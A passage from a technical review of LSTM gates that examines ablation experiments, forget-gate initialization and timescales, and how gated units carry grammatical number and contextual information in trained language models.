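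A single LSTM unit can, however, carry the grammatical number of more than one noun. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs on an artificial language with many nested sentences. In one network, the cell state of unit 23 carried the numbers of three nouns at once. The simplest way to do this is to add each new number to those already stored, which requires the input gate to open while the forget gate stays high, as in a counter. These networks handled longer gaps than they had seen in training but did not systematically handle deeper nesting.

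The Italian network's failure may therefore reflect how rare such sentences are in its training text more than a limit of the unit. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reports that Transformers, which have no LSTM gates, also fail on nested sentences, scoring below chance.

### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues chose the two English units because removing them damaged agreement, so they are poor evidence about the other 1,298 units. The choice did not depend on the gates, so their behavior could still have differed from the standard account. But a high forget gate was likely, since a unit that carries grammatical number past a distractor has to keep its old content or constantly renew it. The closed input gate was less predictable, because a candidate value near zero would also have protected the stored content.

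Not all units that carry number follow this pattern. Ten of the twelve number-carrying units in the English network's second layer take on the distractor's number. In the published Italian network, the second most important unit holds the number less reliably than the first, and the third shows no clear long-range pattern.

The number units are also consistent with the mid-range gate values that Li and colleagues found in their translation model, because two units in a layer of 650 would barely change a histogram of all the layer's gates.

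Switching off single units finds functions that depend on one or two units but misses those that many units share. If two units store the same information and either is enough, switching off one changes nothing. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) used this method on a network that repeats words and found that only two to four units had a large effect in each training run. Such results show that a few units can be indispensable for one task, but the remaining units may still perform most of the network's other functions.

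More recent work selects groups of units instead. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) switched off the top 1% of units for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven large language models. To guard against selecting units by chance, it also checked whether the same units were selected using each half of the test sentences. To learn how common the number units' gate pattern is, researchers would instead have to plot the gates of randomly chosen LSTM units over the same sentences.

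## Networks trained with gates removed

Lakretz and colleagues switched off single units after training, when the rest of the network could no longer adjust. Other researchers removed a whole gate before training and measured how well the network learned without it. These experiments test whether an LSTM needs three separate gates. Researchers can also weaken the candidate before training, which tests the fifth claim of the standard account, that gates only regulate while the candidate supplies the content.

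Researchers usually remove a gate by fixing its value at 1. A unit without an input gate adds every candidate to its cell state in full, and a unit without an output gate always outputs its whole squashed cell state. A unit without a forget gate, as in the 1997 design, keeps everything it has ever added and can cancel stored content only by adding content of the opposite sign.

### Eight variants on three tasks

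The largest comparison is *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015). It covers a standard LSTM with peephole connections and eight variants, each with a single change. The networks were trained to label each frame of a speech recording with one of 61 speech sounds, transcribe handwriting from pen movements, or predict the next notes in chorales by Bach.

A variant may need different training settings from the standard LSTM. Greff and colleagues therefore tried 200 random settings for each combination of network and task, varying the learning rate, the layer size, the momentum and the amount of noise added to the input. The 5,400 training runs took about 15 years of processor time. They compared the 20 best runs of each variant with the 20 best of the standard LSTM. In the table, "worse" means that the difference in average test score was statistically significant,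 and a dash means that it was not.

| Change to the standard LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| No tanh on the cell state | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate | worse | worse | – |
| No output gate | worse | worse | – |
| No tanh on the candidate | worse | worse | – |
| Input gate tied to forget gate, f = 1 − i | – | – | – |
| No peephole connections | – | – | – |
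| Extra connections between the gates | – | – | worse |

Only the forget gate and the tanh on the cell state mattered for all three tasks in this study, and the music task did not require an input gate or an output gate. *xLSTM* (2024) overstates these results when it cites the study as showing that all components of the memory cell are "crucial".

Greff and colleagues suggest that the tanh is needed because the cell state can grow without limit and would otherwise destabilize learning. Tied gates instead keep the cell state between −1 and 1, as in a GRU.

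Tying the two gates made no significant difference on any task, and the best speech result in the study, an error of 29.6%, came from a tied network. A comparison of 20 runs of each kind could have missed a small difference, especially since the runs also differed in their settings. But any advantage of separate gates on these tasks must have been modest.

Textbook examples also don't show what separate gates are for. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a network can leave one unit untouched, with f near 1 and i near 0, while it overwrites another, with f near 0 and i near 1. A tied network can do this too, but it cannot set both of a unit's gates to 1, as an exact counter must, or both to 0, which clears the unit without writing anything new.

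Separate gates may also help when an agent has to keep replacing what it remembers. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on such tasks and found that those with an LSTM performed better at new sequence lengths than those with a GRU, which uses one update gate to control both how much old memory it keeps and how much new information it writes. Both did much better than a recurrent network without gates. The paper attributes the LSTM's advantage to its adaptive forgetting, but a GRU also lacks an output gate and a separate cell state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tying keeping to writing.

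### Arithmetic, XML and English text

Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, removed the same three gates while searching about 10,000 network designs for one better than the LSTM. They kept the number of weights roughly equal across the networks they compared, whereas Greff and colleagues let it vary.

In the arithmetic task, the network read two numbers of up to eight digits, with random letters scattered among the digits, and then produced their sum or difference. In another task, it predicted the next character of artificial XML, in which each closing tag repeats the name of its opening tag. Accuracy on XML is low for every network because the tag names are random letters, which no network can predict when a name first appears. The last column gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank for networks with 20 million weights.

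| Network | Arithmetic, % correct | XML, % correct | Next word, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 89.2 | 42.5 | 81.4 |
| Full LSTM, forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2 | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| No output gate | 86.7 | 42.1 | 82.3 |
| No input gate | 75.1 | 41.4 | 85.1 |
| No forget gate | 29.3 | 23.4 | 100.8 |
| GRU | 89.6 | 46.0 | 91.7 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 29.5 | 32.1 | 97.7 |

Without a forget gate, the LSTM did no better than an ordinary recurrent network at arithmetic and worse on XML. When a sequence was longer than 35 steps, the researchers carried the network's state over from one stretch to the next, so its cells kept accumulating. Gers and colleagues had added the forget gate for continual streams like these.

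Jozefowicz and colleagues call the forget gate relatively unimportant for language modelling. This is roughly true of their smaller models, with 5 million weights, where removing it raised perplexity from about 110 to 120. But in their larger models, removing it raised perplexity from 81.4 to 100.8, which is worse than the ordinary recurrent network's 97.7.

Removing the input gate lowered accuracy most in arithmetic, by 14 percentage points, compared with about one on XML. Arithmetic is also the task with irrelevant letters in its input, so the result fits the third claim, that the input gate admits what matters and blocks the rest. However, the network still got 75% right without the gate, so it must have ignored many of the letters by other means.

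Removing the output gate had little effect. However, the paper's equations apply tanh to this gate instead of the sigmoid. If that is not a misprint, the gate could also reverse the sign of the cell's output, and the result may not apply to the standard LSTM.

The music results partly agree with those of Greff and colleagues. With dropout, the LSTM without an input gate and the LSTM without an output gate had the best scores on a collection of folk tunes. On a collection of piano pieces, even the LSTM without a forget gate scored slightly better than the full one.

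### The forget gate's starting value

Jozefowicz and colleagues found that a change to the starting weights helped more than most changes to the design. Without a bias, the forget gate starts near 0.5, so the stored content and the error signal both halve at every step. A positive bias raises the starting value:

| Initial bias | Forget gate at the start | Content left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
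| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 28% |

A bias of 1 improved the LSTM on all three tasks in the previous table, although the LSTM still trailed the GRU on XML. Gers and colleagues had proposed a positive bias in 2000, but many practitioners did not know about it. Jozefowicz and colleagues recommend it for every LSTM and warn that, without it, people might wrongly conclude that an LSTM cannot learn long-range dependencies.

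The forget-gate bias also matters for interpreting the ablations. An LSTM without a forget gate has f = 1 from the start and loses nothing, while a full LSTM with no forget-gate bias starts out losing half its content at every step. The full LSTM still performs much better despite starting with the shorter memory, so the network without a forget gate must fail because it cannot discard old content.

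None of these experiments shows that the forget gate has to change from one step to the next. The variants had either a learned forget gate or one fixed at 1, and a gate fixed at 0.9 would also let old content fade.

### Networks with only a forget gate

Two research groups kept only the forget gate. Wu and King first removed each gate in turn from the LSTM in their speech synthesizer and asked 30 listeners which version sounded more natural. The listeners preferred the full LSTM to the version without a forget gate in 74.3% of comparisons and preferred the version without it in 20.3%. They had no significant preference between the full LSTM and the versions without an input gate or an output gate.

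Wu and King then built a simplified network with no output gate or peephole connections, in which the input gate is one minus the forget gate. The listeners preferred the full LSTM in 46.5% of comparisons and the simplified network in 45.3%, although the simplified network had half as many weights in its recurrent layer.

This result may depend on the network's input. The synthesizer receives a ready-made description of each phoneme and its context. Most of this is relevant, so an input gate would have little to block. Greff and colleagues found that the input and output gates mattered in speech recognition, where the input consists of measurements of the sound.

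Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby built a similar network, which they named JANET, for "just another network". They also removed the tanh from the cell state:

```
cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ gₜ
hₜ = cₜ
```

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate" reports that an LSTM with only a forget gate got better results when each unit added slightly more than it let go. To do this, the paper subtracts 1 from the forget gate's weighted sum before computing the share of the candidate to add. With the forget gate at 0.9, the unit then adds 23% of the candidate instead of 10%.

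The table gives the average and standard deviation of accuracy, in percent, over ten training runs. In the digit tasks, the network receives an image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, over 784 steps. In the heartbeat task, it classifies heartbeats into four types.

| Task | Full LSTM | Forget gate only | Ordinary recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.5 ± 0.2 | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 10.8 ± 0.7 |
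| Digits with shuffled pixels | 91.0 ± 0.5 | 92.5 ± 0.8 | 67.8 ± 20.2 |
| Heartbeats | 87.4 ± 0.1 | 89.4 ± 0.2 | 73.5 ± 4.5 |

Both gated networks started with biases derived from the length of the task, so the bias does not explain the difference between them. The bias did matter on another task, which required repeating ten symbols after 500 steps. A full LSTM with the usual bias did no better than a network without memory, while one with the longer-range bias learned the task. The forget-only network learned it faster and better.

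Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's study does not show which change produced the gains, because their forget-only network also lacks the tanh and adds more than it forgets. They suggest that the network is easier to train because the error signal passes through fewer squashing functions. Greff and colleagues found the tanh essential, but their input and forget gates were separate, so the cell state could grow much further.

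The digit and heartbeat tasks also require only one answer, after the last step. An output gate that withholds content until it is needed is therefore less useful there than in a language model, which makes a prediction at every word. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby expect the full LSTM to do better at predicting the next word, but they did not test this.

### Brain images without a forget gate

In one study, removing the forget gate seemed to help. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, compared LSTMs with the brain activity of eight people who read a chapter of the first Harry Potter book in a scanner. They trained a language model with 50 units on the book's other chapters and ran it on the chapter read in the scanner. They fitted a linear formula to predict each brain image from the model's cell states.

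The score is the similarity between the predicted and actual images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full LSTM's cell states scored 0.862 and its hidden states 0.612. When the researchers fixed each gate at 1 in turn and retrained the model, the predictions got worse without an input gate or an output gate, but seemed to improve without a forget gate.

Qian and colleagues suggest that one chapter is short enough for a network to manage without forgetting, and that reading draws on information from the whole document. Their method of measuring brain activity may matter as much. The scanner took one image every two seconds, and readers saw a new word every half second, so each image covered four words. The scanner also recorded blood oxygen, an indirect measure of neural activity. A cell state that never forgets is a running total that changes slowly relative to its size, so it may match such a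 signal better than a cell state that is cleared at every new clause.

A simpler method supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the LSTM with the average of the vectors for all the words read so far, which uses no gates and ignores word order, the similarity was still 0.817. A slowly changing summary of the text can therefore produce much of the score.

The other ablations scored networks on what they had learned to do. Here the network learned to predict words, but the score measured how well its cell states matched brain images, using a formula the researchers fitted afterwards. A network without a forget gate could therefore be worse at predicting words and still have cell states that match the brain images better.

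### The cell state as a weighted sum

The cell equation shows how the forget and input gates divide the work. Suppose that a unit starts with an empty cell state. After three steps, it contains:

```
c₁ = i₁ g₁
c₂ = f₂ c₁ + i₂ g₂ = f₂ i₁ g₁ + i₂ g₂
c₃ = f₃ c₂ + i₃ g₃ = f₃ f₂ i₁ g₁ + f₃ i₂ g₂ + i₃ g₃
```

The third line contains each candidate once, multiplied by the input gate at its own step and by every later forget gate. The same pattern holds for any number of steps:

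```
cₜ = w₁ g₁ + w₂ g₂ + … + wₜ gₜ
where  wⱼ = iⱼ × fⱼ₊₁ × fⱼ₊₂ × … × fₜ
```

In the example *The lamps near her glow*, the unit has an almost empty cell state before *lamps*. Three steps later, at *her*, the cell state is made up as follows:

| Word | Candidate | Weight at *her* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamps | 0.90 | 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.912 | 0.821 |
| near | −0.40 | 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.029 | −0.012 |
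| her | −0.90 | 0.03 | −0.027 |

The contributions add up to 0.78, as in the original table. The candidate for *her* is as large as the one for *lamps*, but it has about a thirtieth of the weight.

Because no gate exceeds 1, the weight of a word can only fall as the network processes later words. If the input gate gives a word a weight of 0.03, its weight in that unit can never rise above 0.03. At each step, the forget gate lowers the weights of all earlier words by the same factor, so a unit cannot drop one old word and keep another.

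In the formula, fixing the forget gate at 1 gives each word a permanent weight equal to its input gate value. Fixing the input gate at 1 always gives the newest word a weight of 1, so the unit can keep an irrelevant word out only if the word's candidate value is close to zero. Otherwise, it must erase the word later, along with everything before it. With tied gates, the weights never add up to more than 1, so the cell state is a weighted average instead of a sum that can keep growing.

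### A candidate that ignores context

In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) used this formula to question the usual view that the ordinary recurrent network inside an LSTM does the computing and the gates only help it to learn over long gaps. This inner network produces the candidate, which in a standard LSTM depends on the current word and the previous hidden state, just as the whole state of an ordinary recurrent network does. The gates combine the inner network's outputs into a weighted sum.

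To test this, Levy and colleagues replaced the candidate with a fixed function of the current word:

```
gₜ = W_g xₜ
```

A word now has the same candidate wherever it appears, so context can affect the cell state only through the weights, which the gates determine.

They trained this network and three others on four language tasks. One of the others was the same network without its output gate. Another kept all three gates but computed them, like the candidate, from the current word alone. The last was an ordinary recurrent network, with no gates and no separate cell state. The tasks were predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, finding the answer to a question in a text, parsing sentences into a tree of grammatical relations, and translating from English to German. Better performance means lower perplexity but higher values for the other scores.

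| Network | Next word, perplexity | Questions, first system | Questions, second system | Parsing | Translation, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 78.8 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 88.1 | 38.2 |
| Candidate ignores context | 76.0 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 88.5 | 37.8 |
| Same, without output gate | 78.5 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 88.3 | 38.4 |
| Candidate and gates ignore context | 82.9 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 88.0 | 37.0 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 126.1 | 73.3 | 66.5 | 84.6 | 26.5 |

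With the simpler candidate, the LSTM got better at predicting the next word, at parsing and in one of the two question-answering systems. It scored one point lower in the other system and 0.4 BLEU lower in translation. These drops may be due to chance, because the scores recovered when the researchers also removed the output gate. They trained the full LSTM five times but reported only one score for each simplified network.

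The training settings favoured the full LSTM because other researchers had tuned them for it. For translation, Levy and colleagues simplified only the encoder, so the rest of the system could have partly compensated.

Making the gates ignore context as well hurt performance more. Perplexity rose from 76.0 to 82.9 and translation lost another 0.9 BLEU, though parsing hardly changed. In language modelling, then, the previous hidden state is more useful to the gates than to the candidate. The comparison is incomplete because Levy and colleagues didn't test an ordinary candidate with gates that ignore context.

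The ordinary recurrent network did much worse than all the others. It lacks the additive cell state as well as the gates, so its poor scores don't show how much the gates alone contribute. Levy and colleagues think the additive connection, which carries the cell state from one step to the next, matters most.

The simplified candidate also has no tanh. Greff and colleagues found that removing only that tanh made speech and handwriting recognition worse but had no significant effect on music modelling. They expected language modelling to behave like music modelling, and Levy and colleagues' results fit this expectation.

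### What the gates can compute

The fifth claim implies that a network with a weakened candidate should perform much worse, but in these language tasks it did not. The gates performed functions that the standard account attributes to the candidate.

A hypothetical example shows how gates can do this. Suppose that a unit in a network that rates reviews has a candidate of 0.8 for *good*, whatever word comes before it. After *very*, the input gate is at 0.9 and the unit adds 0.72 to its cell state. After *not*, the gate is at 0.1 and the unit adds 0.08. A second unit has a candidate of −0.8 for *good* and an input gate that opens only after *not*. Neither candidate depends on the context, but together the two units distinguish *very good* from *not good* because their input gates take the previous hidden state as input.

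Part of the fifth claim still holds, because the candidate supplies what each word contributes by itself, such as the plural of *lamps*. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the candidates at the subject carry much of the number information. A noun's form usually shows its number, so even a candidate that ignores context could supply it.

Levy and colleagues also plotted the weights that their networks without an output gate gave to earlier words in example sentences. In the language model, the weights on common function words faded quickly, while those on rare words that signalled the topic lasted over long distances. The parser was more likely to keep weight on function words that help determine the grammar, and its weights on the main word of a phrase often lasted until the phrase ended. Both patterns fit the idea that the gates keep what the task requires. But each plotted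 value combines the weights of all units, so the plots do not show whether any single unit erased its content at the right moment.

### How a retrained network replaces a gate

A good score after retraining shows that a network can learn the task without a gate, but a network that has the gate may still use it. In the lamp example, a network trained with the input gate fixed at 1 could instead learn a candidate close to zero at *near*. It would score the same as the original network, even though the original relied on its input gate.

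Levy and colleagues' simplified networks had to learn to use the gates for context, because they had no other way to take it into account within a layer. In an ordinary LSTM, the candidate can also take context into account, and their experiment does not measure how much it does.

Other layers can also take over. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, seem to have run the closest later experiment. In their minimal LSTM, the candidate and the gates depend only on the current input, and there is no output gate. They trained it to copy certain symbols from a sequence and ignore the rest:

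| Layers | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 96.0 |

With one layer, the gates cannot depend on earlier symbols. A second layer takes the first layer's output as its input, and that output depends on earlier symbols, so the second layer's gates can depend on context again. The parser and the translation encoder in Levy and colleagues' experiment also had several layers, which may be why removing context from the gate calculations did so little damage.

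Feng and colleagues also trained a minimal GRU, which uses a single gate to control both how much old content it keeps and how much new content it adds. It scored 96.8% with two layers and 99.5% with three, better than the minimal LSTM. They think separate gates make the balance between old and new content harder to learn, because training can push the two gates in different directions. Separate gates can therefore lower a score even if the network uses both.

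One gate might also compensate for the loss of another, in which case removing all of them should hurt performance more than removing any one. *gLSTM* (2025) reports this comparison for a network that applies LSTM-like gates to graphs. On a benchmark of peptide molecules, the network scored between 0.709 and 0.724 with one gate removed and 0.718 with all of them removed, so in that network the remaining gates were not compensating for the missing one.

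Altering a gate after training gives quite different results from training without it, because the network has no chance to reorganize. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a trained network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban solved no levels when its output gate was fixed at its average value. Several of the retrained LSTMs performed well without this gate.

*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) studies Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and carry an LSTM-like memory between repeats. When the trained model's output gate was closed for one repeat, accuracy was at least 93% at that repeat but only 56 to 75% at the next. The retraining studies fixed gates at 1, which is less disruptive than closing them, so the size of the damage is not directly comparable.

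A poor score after retraining can be just as hard to interpret. Removing a gate changes how the error signal travels during training, so a network may do badly because the change made it harder to train. Qian and colleagues give this explanation for the sharp drop without an output gate. The LSTM that failed to repeat ten symbols after 500 steps had all three gates, and it succeeded when given a different starting bias.

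## Forget gates as fixed rates of decay

The retraining experiments do not show whether the forget gate has to change from word to word. According to the second claim of the standard account, it does, because events such as a new subject make old content outdated. Another interpretation is that the gate mostly sets how fast each unit fades, so that some units fade within a word or two and others over hundreds of words, regardless of what the words are.

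If the forget gate responds to events, its value within a single unit should vary a lot over time. A gate that sets a rate of decay should instead stay nearly constant within each unit, with values that differ between units.

### The timescale of a constant gate

A unit whose forget gate stays at f, and that adds nothing to its cell state, keeps a share fⁿ of its content after n steps. At the timescale T, this share has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%. Taking logarithms gives T ln f = −1, so

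```
T = −1 / ln f
```

| Forget gate f | Timescale in steps | Steps until half is left | Weighted sum inside the sigmoid | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69 | 4.6 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 693 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |

When the forget gate's value is 0.9 or higher, raising its weighted sum by about 2.3 makes the timescale roughly ten times longer. The unit's bias is part of that sum, so the bias alone can set the timescale anywhere from one step to a thousand.

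### Why changes of speed call for gates

In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) derived gates from the requirement that a network handle the same sequence played faster or slower, rather than from a need to erase information. Ordinary recurrent networks handle such changes badly, and inserting a few blanks between all the symbols can make a task impossible for them to learn.

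Their argument has five steps:

1. Treat time as continuous. At every moment, the state of an ordinary network moves towards a new value, so that dh/dt = tanh(W x + U h + b) − h. Advancing by one whole step gives the usual equation for a recurrent network.
2. Play the input at a constant speed α, where α = 0.1 means one new symbol every ten steps. The state should then change at a tenth of its former rate, so the right-hand side acquires the factor α.
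3. Return to whole steps. The network now keeps a fixed share, 1 − α, of its old state and adds a share α of the new value. This is a leaky network, and its timescale is about 1/α.
4. Let the speed vary. The factor α must then vary too, and the network has to estimate it from the input. A learned gate, g, can do this.
5. Give each unit its own gate, because a signal may contain fast and slow processes at once.

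The result is

```
hₜ = (1 − gₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + gₜ ⊙ tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)
```

This has the same form as the LSTM's cell equation with tied gates, where 1 − g is the forget gate and g is the input gate. The argument does not derive an output gate. It also covers only sequences that slow down, because a network cannot recover symbols that a faster sequence skips. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) restates the argument and concludes that the gates' main role is to fit the changing speed. It adds that a network trained at one speed needs only rescaled gates to work at another constant speed. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) studies such adjustments to trained networks.

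The third step needs only a fixed rate of decay, while the fourth needs a gate that changes. Tallec and Ollivier tested the difference by having networks output the previous character in a random string. They stretched the strings by repeating every character either a fixed or a random number of times. All the networks had 64 units, and the leaky network learned one constant rate for each unit.

With a fixed number of repeats, the leaky and gated networks solved the task perfectly, while the ordinary network failed once the stretching became moderate. With random repeats, only the gated network was perfect. It had to hold the previous character while the current one repeated and replace it when a new one arrived. Its gates probably responded to these changes of character, but Tallec and Ollivier report only the networks' errors, not their gate values.

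Fixed rates also work well on data that arrive at a steady speed. Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, trained a leaky network to classify handwritten digits one pixel at a time. Its accuracy was 94.6%, or 90.7% with shuffled pixels. Both scores are within four points of the full LSTM's in van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's experiments and more than 20 points above their ordinary recurrent network's. The training methods differed, so small gaps between the scores mean little, but a constant rate of decay evidently accounts for much of the LSTM's improvement over an ordinary network.

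### Setting the biases from the expected delays

If a task requires memory over about T steps, the forget gate should start near 1 − 1/T and the input gate near 1/T. The sigmoid gives these values when the biases are ln(T − 1) and −ln(T − 1). Tallec and Ollivier therefore propose drawing the starting biases at random:

```
b_f = ln(u),  with u drawn evenly between 1 and T_max − 1
bᵢ  = −b_f
```

Here T_max is the longest delay that the network should bridge. They call this method chrono initialization. It sets only the starting values, because they did not want to tie a gate to one value permanently. They write that an abrupt change of timescale can be useful if rare events occur.

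They compared these biases with the usual forget-gate bias of 1. When the network had to repeat ten symbols after 500 or 2,000 steps, the new biases did much better. When it had to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, it learned seven times faster with the new biases. On digits with shuffled pixels, they raised the best validation accuracy from 95.4% to 96.3%.

The score for predicting the next character of Wikipedia text improved only from 1.38 to 1.37, where lower is better. Tallec and Ollivier suspect that short-range dependencies dominate this task.

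The formula also gives most units long timescales. With T_max at 1,000, half of the units start with timescales above 500 steps, and only about one in a hundred starts below ten. Gu and colleagues found that this hurt a language model trained on a large collection of Wikipedia articles, which had a perplexity of 36.4, compared with 35.8 for a standard LSTM. When they instead started the forget gates evenly spread between 0 and 1, perplexity fell to 34.9. With that spread, half of the gates start below 0.5 and only one in a hundred starts above 0.99, so the network has a few slow units and many fast ones.

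### Why gates near 1 are hard to train

The starting values matter because training moves a gate slowly when it is already close to 1. The slope of the sigmoid, f(1 − f), scales both the change that training makes to the weights and the effect of that change on the gate. The gate therefore moves at a speed proportional to the square of the slope. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ohno, Kanai and Ida, 2022) derives this result for a simplified problem. If raising each gate would reduce the error at the same rate, plain gradient descent moves a gate at 0.9 about 8 times more slowly than a gate at 0.5, and a gate at 0.99 about 640 times more slowly.

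In an experiment on adding numbers across 5,000 steps, timescales set by chrono initialization did not change during training. Gu and colleagues saw much the same in the copying task, where gates that started near 1 barely changed. A long timescale in a trained network can therefore reflect the starting bias more than anything the network learned.

Gu and colleagues added a second gate, the refine gate r, which adjusts the first:

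```
effective gate = r (1 − (1 − f)²) + (1 − r) f²
```

If f is 0.9, the refine gate can move the effective gate anywhere between 0.81 and 0.99. This gives timescales from 4.7 to 99.5 steps while f stays where the sigmoid is less flat. In the copying task, forget gates that started evenly spread reached extreme values when the refine gate was added, and the network solved the task. The refine gate did not perform well without the even spread.

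Ohno and colleagues instead changed the squashing function from σ(z) to σ(sinh(z)). The new function flattens out even sooner than the sigmoid, but it is steeper at the same gate value. It reaches 0.999 at a weighted sum of 2.6, where its slope is 0.007, while the sigmoid reaches 0.999 at 6.9, where its slope is 0.001. In the adding task, the new gates' timescales grew to thousands of steps, far longer than those of the sigmoid gates.

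A small change to the squashing function produces much longer timescales, so an ordinary LSTM may have few slow units even if they would help with the task.

### Timescales in trained language models

In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) estimated timescales from the forget gates of a trained three-layer LSTM. They averaged each unit's forget gate value over all the words in a set of Penn Treebank test sequences and put the average into the formula for T. The timescales ranged up to 150 words, but more than 90% were below ten words.

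They had predicted the shape of this distribution from the statistics of language. The amount of information that one word gives about another falls with distance according to a power law, which means in proportion to t⁻ᵈ for some constant d. A single fading unit loses content much faster. With a timescale of ten words, it keeps 37% after 10 words and 0.005% after 100, while a power law with d = 0.5 falls only by a factor of about three over the same stretch. A mixture of fast and slow units can come close to a power law, however, if the share of units with timescale T is proportional to

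```
T^−(d+1) × e^(−1/T)
```

This is an inverse gamma distribution, with many short timescales and a long tail of longer ones. It fitted the trained network better than a narrow bell curve. Mahto and colleagues compared only these two shapes, though, and other skewed distributions might fit just as well.

The control experiment is more convincing. The same network was trained on artificial text in which each word depended only on the word before it. The timescales now clustered around half a step, which corresponds to an average forget gate value of about 0.14. Training had adapted the average decay rates to how far back the useful information lay.

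Mahto and colleagues then assigned timescales before training. They set the biases of the 1,150 units in the second layer to follow an inverse gamma distribution and kept them fixed during training. About 80% of the units received timescales below 20 words, and the rest received timescales of up to thousands of words. The first layer received timescales of three and four words, and the third learned its own. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, grouped by how often the predicted word occurs in the training text.

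| Occurrences of the word | Ordinary LSTM | Assigned timescales |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184 | 176 |
| Fewer than 100 | 2,253 | 2,101 |
| All words | 61.4 | 59.7 |

The overall gain is small but reliable. Averaged over five training runs, it is about two points on both this text and a larger one, with standard errors below 0.3. Predictions improved most for the rarest words and not at all for the most frequent. Rare words tend to depend on the topic of a passage, which a network has to remember for more than a few words.

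Setting groups of 50 units to zero in the trained network gave a matching result. Zeroing units with timescales between 20 and 300 words hurt predictions of rare words most, while zeroing the fastest units mostly hurt predictions of the most frequent words.

The assigned timescales that worked best included more slow units than the timescales the ordinary network learned. The shape parameter of the distribution, which corresponds to d, was 0.56 for the assigned timescales and 1.4 for the learned ones, and a lower value means more slow units. This fits the finding that gates are hard to train to values close to 1.

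Mahto and colleagues fixed only the biases, so the current word and the hidden state could still raise or lower every gate. The gains show that a good spread of typical rates helps, whether or not the gates also respond to events, but they do not show that a forget gate should be constant.

### Replacing the earlier context

A timescale can also be measured without looking at the gates. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, did this for the English network where Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by a comma and the word *and*. They kept the second part and replaced the first with 30 passages from elsewhere in the novel.

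The second part is the same in every version, so any difference in a unit's activation while the network processes it must come from the earlier context. Chien and colleagues defined the unit's timescale as the number of words until this difference halved. In the second layer, about 70% of the units had timescales below three words, and about 13% had timescales above seven.

The two distributions agree fairly well. Mahto and colleagues measured the time until 37% remains, and Chien and colleagues measured the time until half remains, so ten words on the first scale correspond to about seven on the second. Under 10% of the units in one network and about 13% in the other have longer timescales than this. The networks and texts differ, so this comparison provides no information about individual units.

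Mahto and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by removing a word from the input and tracking how fast the resulting difference in the cell state faded. In the network with assigned timescales, the difference faded more slowly in groups of units with longer timescales.

The measures may well diverge in an ordinary trained LSTM, because the formula assumes that nothing enters the cell after the start, but a network can copy information from one unit to another or keep renewing it. A unit with a low forget gate may therefore still depend on distant words.

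Ohno and Kumagai tested the assumption by computing how strongly the final error depended on the input at each earlier step. In LSTMs with random starting weights, this influence shrank exponentially with distance, as the formula predicts. After training on digits or motion-sensor data, it no longer shrank exponentially. They conclude that the forget gate represents the timescale at least early in training, which justifies using the formula to set the biases. For a trained network, the formula gives the rate at which a cell's value would decay if nothing were added to it, but the network's memory may last longer or shorter than that rate implies.

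### Slow averages and sudden resets

Averaging a forget gate over time can hide the events that the second claim describes. Mahto and colleagues used the arithmetic mean of the gate values. Ohno and colleagues define the timescale by the geometric mean, which is the constant gate value that would leave the same amount of the original cell state at the end. The table compares three hypothetical gates over 20 steps. The last one stays at 0.99 for 19 steps and then drops to 0.01.

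| Forget gate | Left after 10 steps | After 19 | After 20 | Timescale from ordinary average | Timescale from geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.941 throughout | 54% | 31% | 30% | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.787 throughout | 9% | 1% | 0.8% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.99, then 0.01 | 90% | 83% | 0.8% | 16.4 | 4.2 |

A single decay rate cannot describe a unit that keeps its content and then erases it. The arithmetic mean of the resetting gate's values implies slow decay, although almost nothing remains at the end. The geometric mean gives the right amount at the end but implies that most of the content was gone by the tenth step.

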